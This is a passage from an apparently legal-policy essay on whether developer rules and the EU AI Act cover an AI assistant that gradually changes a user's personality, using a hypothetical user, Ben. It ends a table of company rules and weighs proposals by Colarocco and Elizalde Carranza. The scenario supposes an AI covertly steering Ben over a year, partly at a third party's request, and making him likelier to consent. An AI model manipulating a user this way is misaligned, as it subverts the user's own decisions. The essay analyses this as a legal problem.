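| OpenAI's Model Spec | Company's own rule | No manipulation or hidden agenda | Probably against the rules |
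| Google DeepMind's framework | Company's own rule | Severe harm on a large scale | Not covered |

The clearest objections to the steering therefore come from rules that companies can withdraw. Colarocco wants EU law to directly forbid subverting people's independent decisions, whatever technology is used. He is mainly worried about techniques outside the Act's definition of AI, such as an endless feed that a company has tuned by ordinary testing. But his proposal would also help Ben, because it treats the subverted decision as the harm. Elizalde Carranza thinks existing rights could be enough if courts reinterpret them for new technology. This may work for a general right such as mental integrity, but it is less promising for the ban on manipulation, because courts can't easily disregard the ban's requirement of "significant harm".

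Even a law that required consent for all such changes would leave some of Ben's problems unsolved. The developers' rules distinguish users from third parties, but Ben is both. His sister can make her request in her own conversation, and the AI can act on it the next day in his. None of the rules in the table clearly settles whether her wish may affect what the AI tells him. The rules also set no limit on how much a slow change may add up to, and no baseline for measuring it. Several require free and informed consent, but none deals with an AI that has spent a year making Ben more likely to consent.

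Outgoing Ben probably won't complain about the change, but under the AI Act anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can, including one of his old friends. A regulator that found a violation could fine the company and take the system off the market. No rule in the table covers whether the company should also offer to change Ben back.
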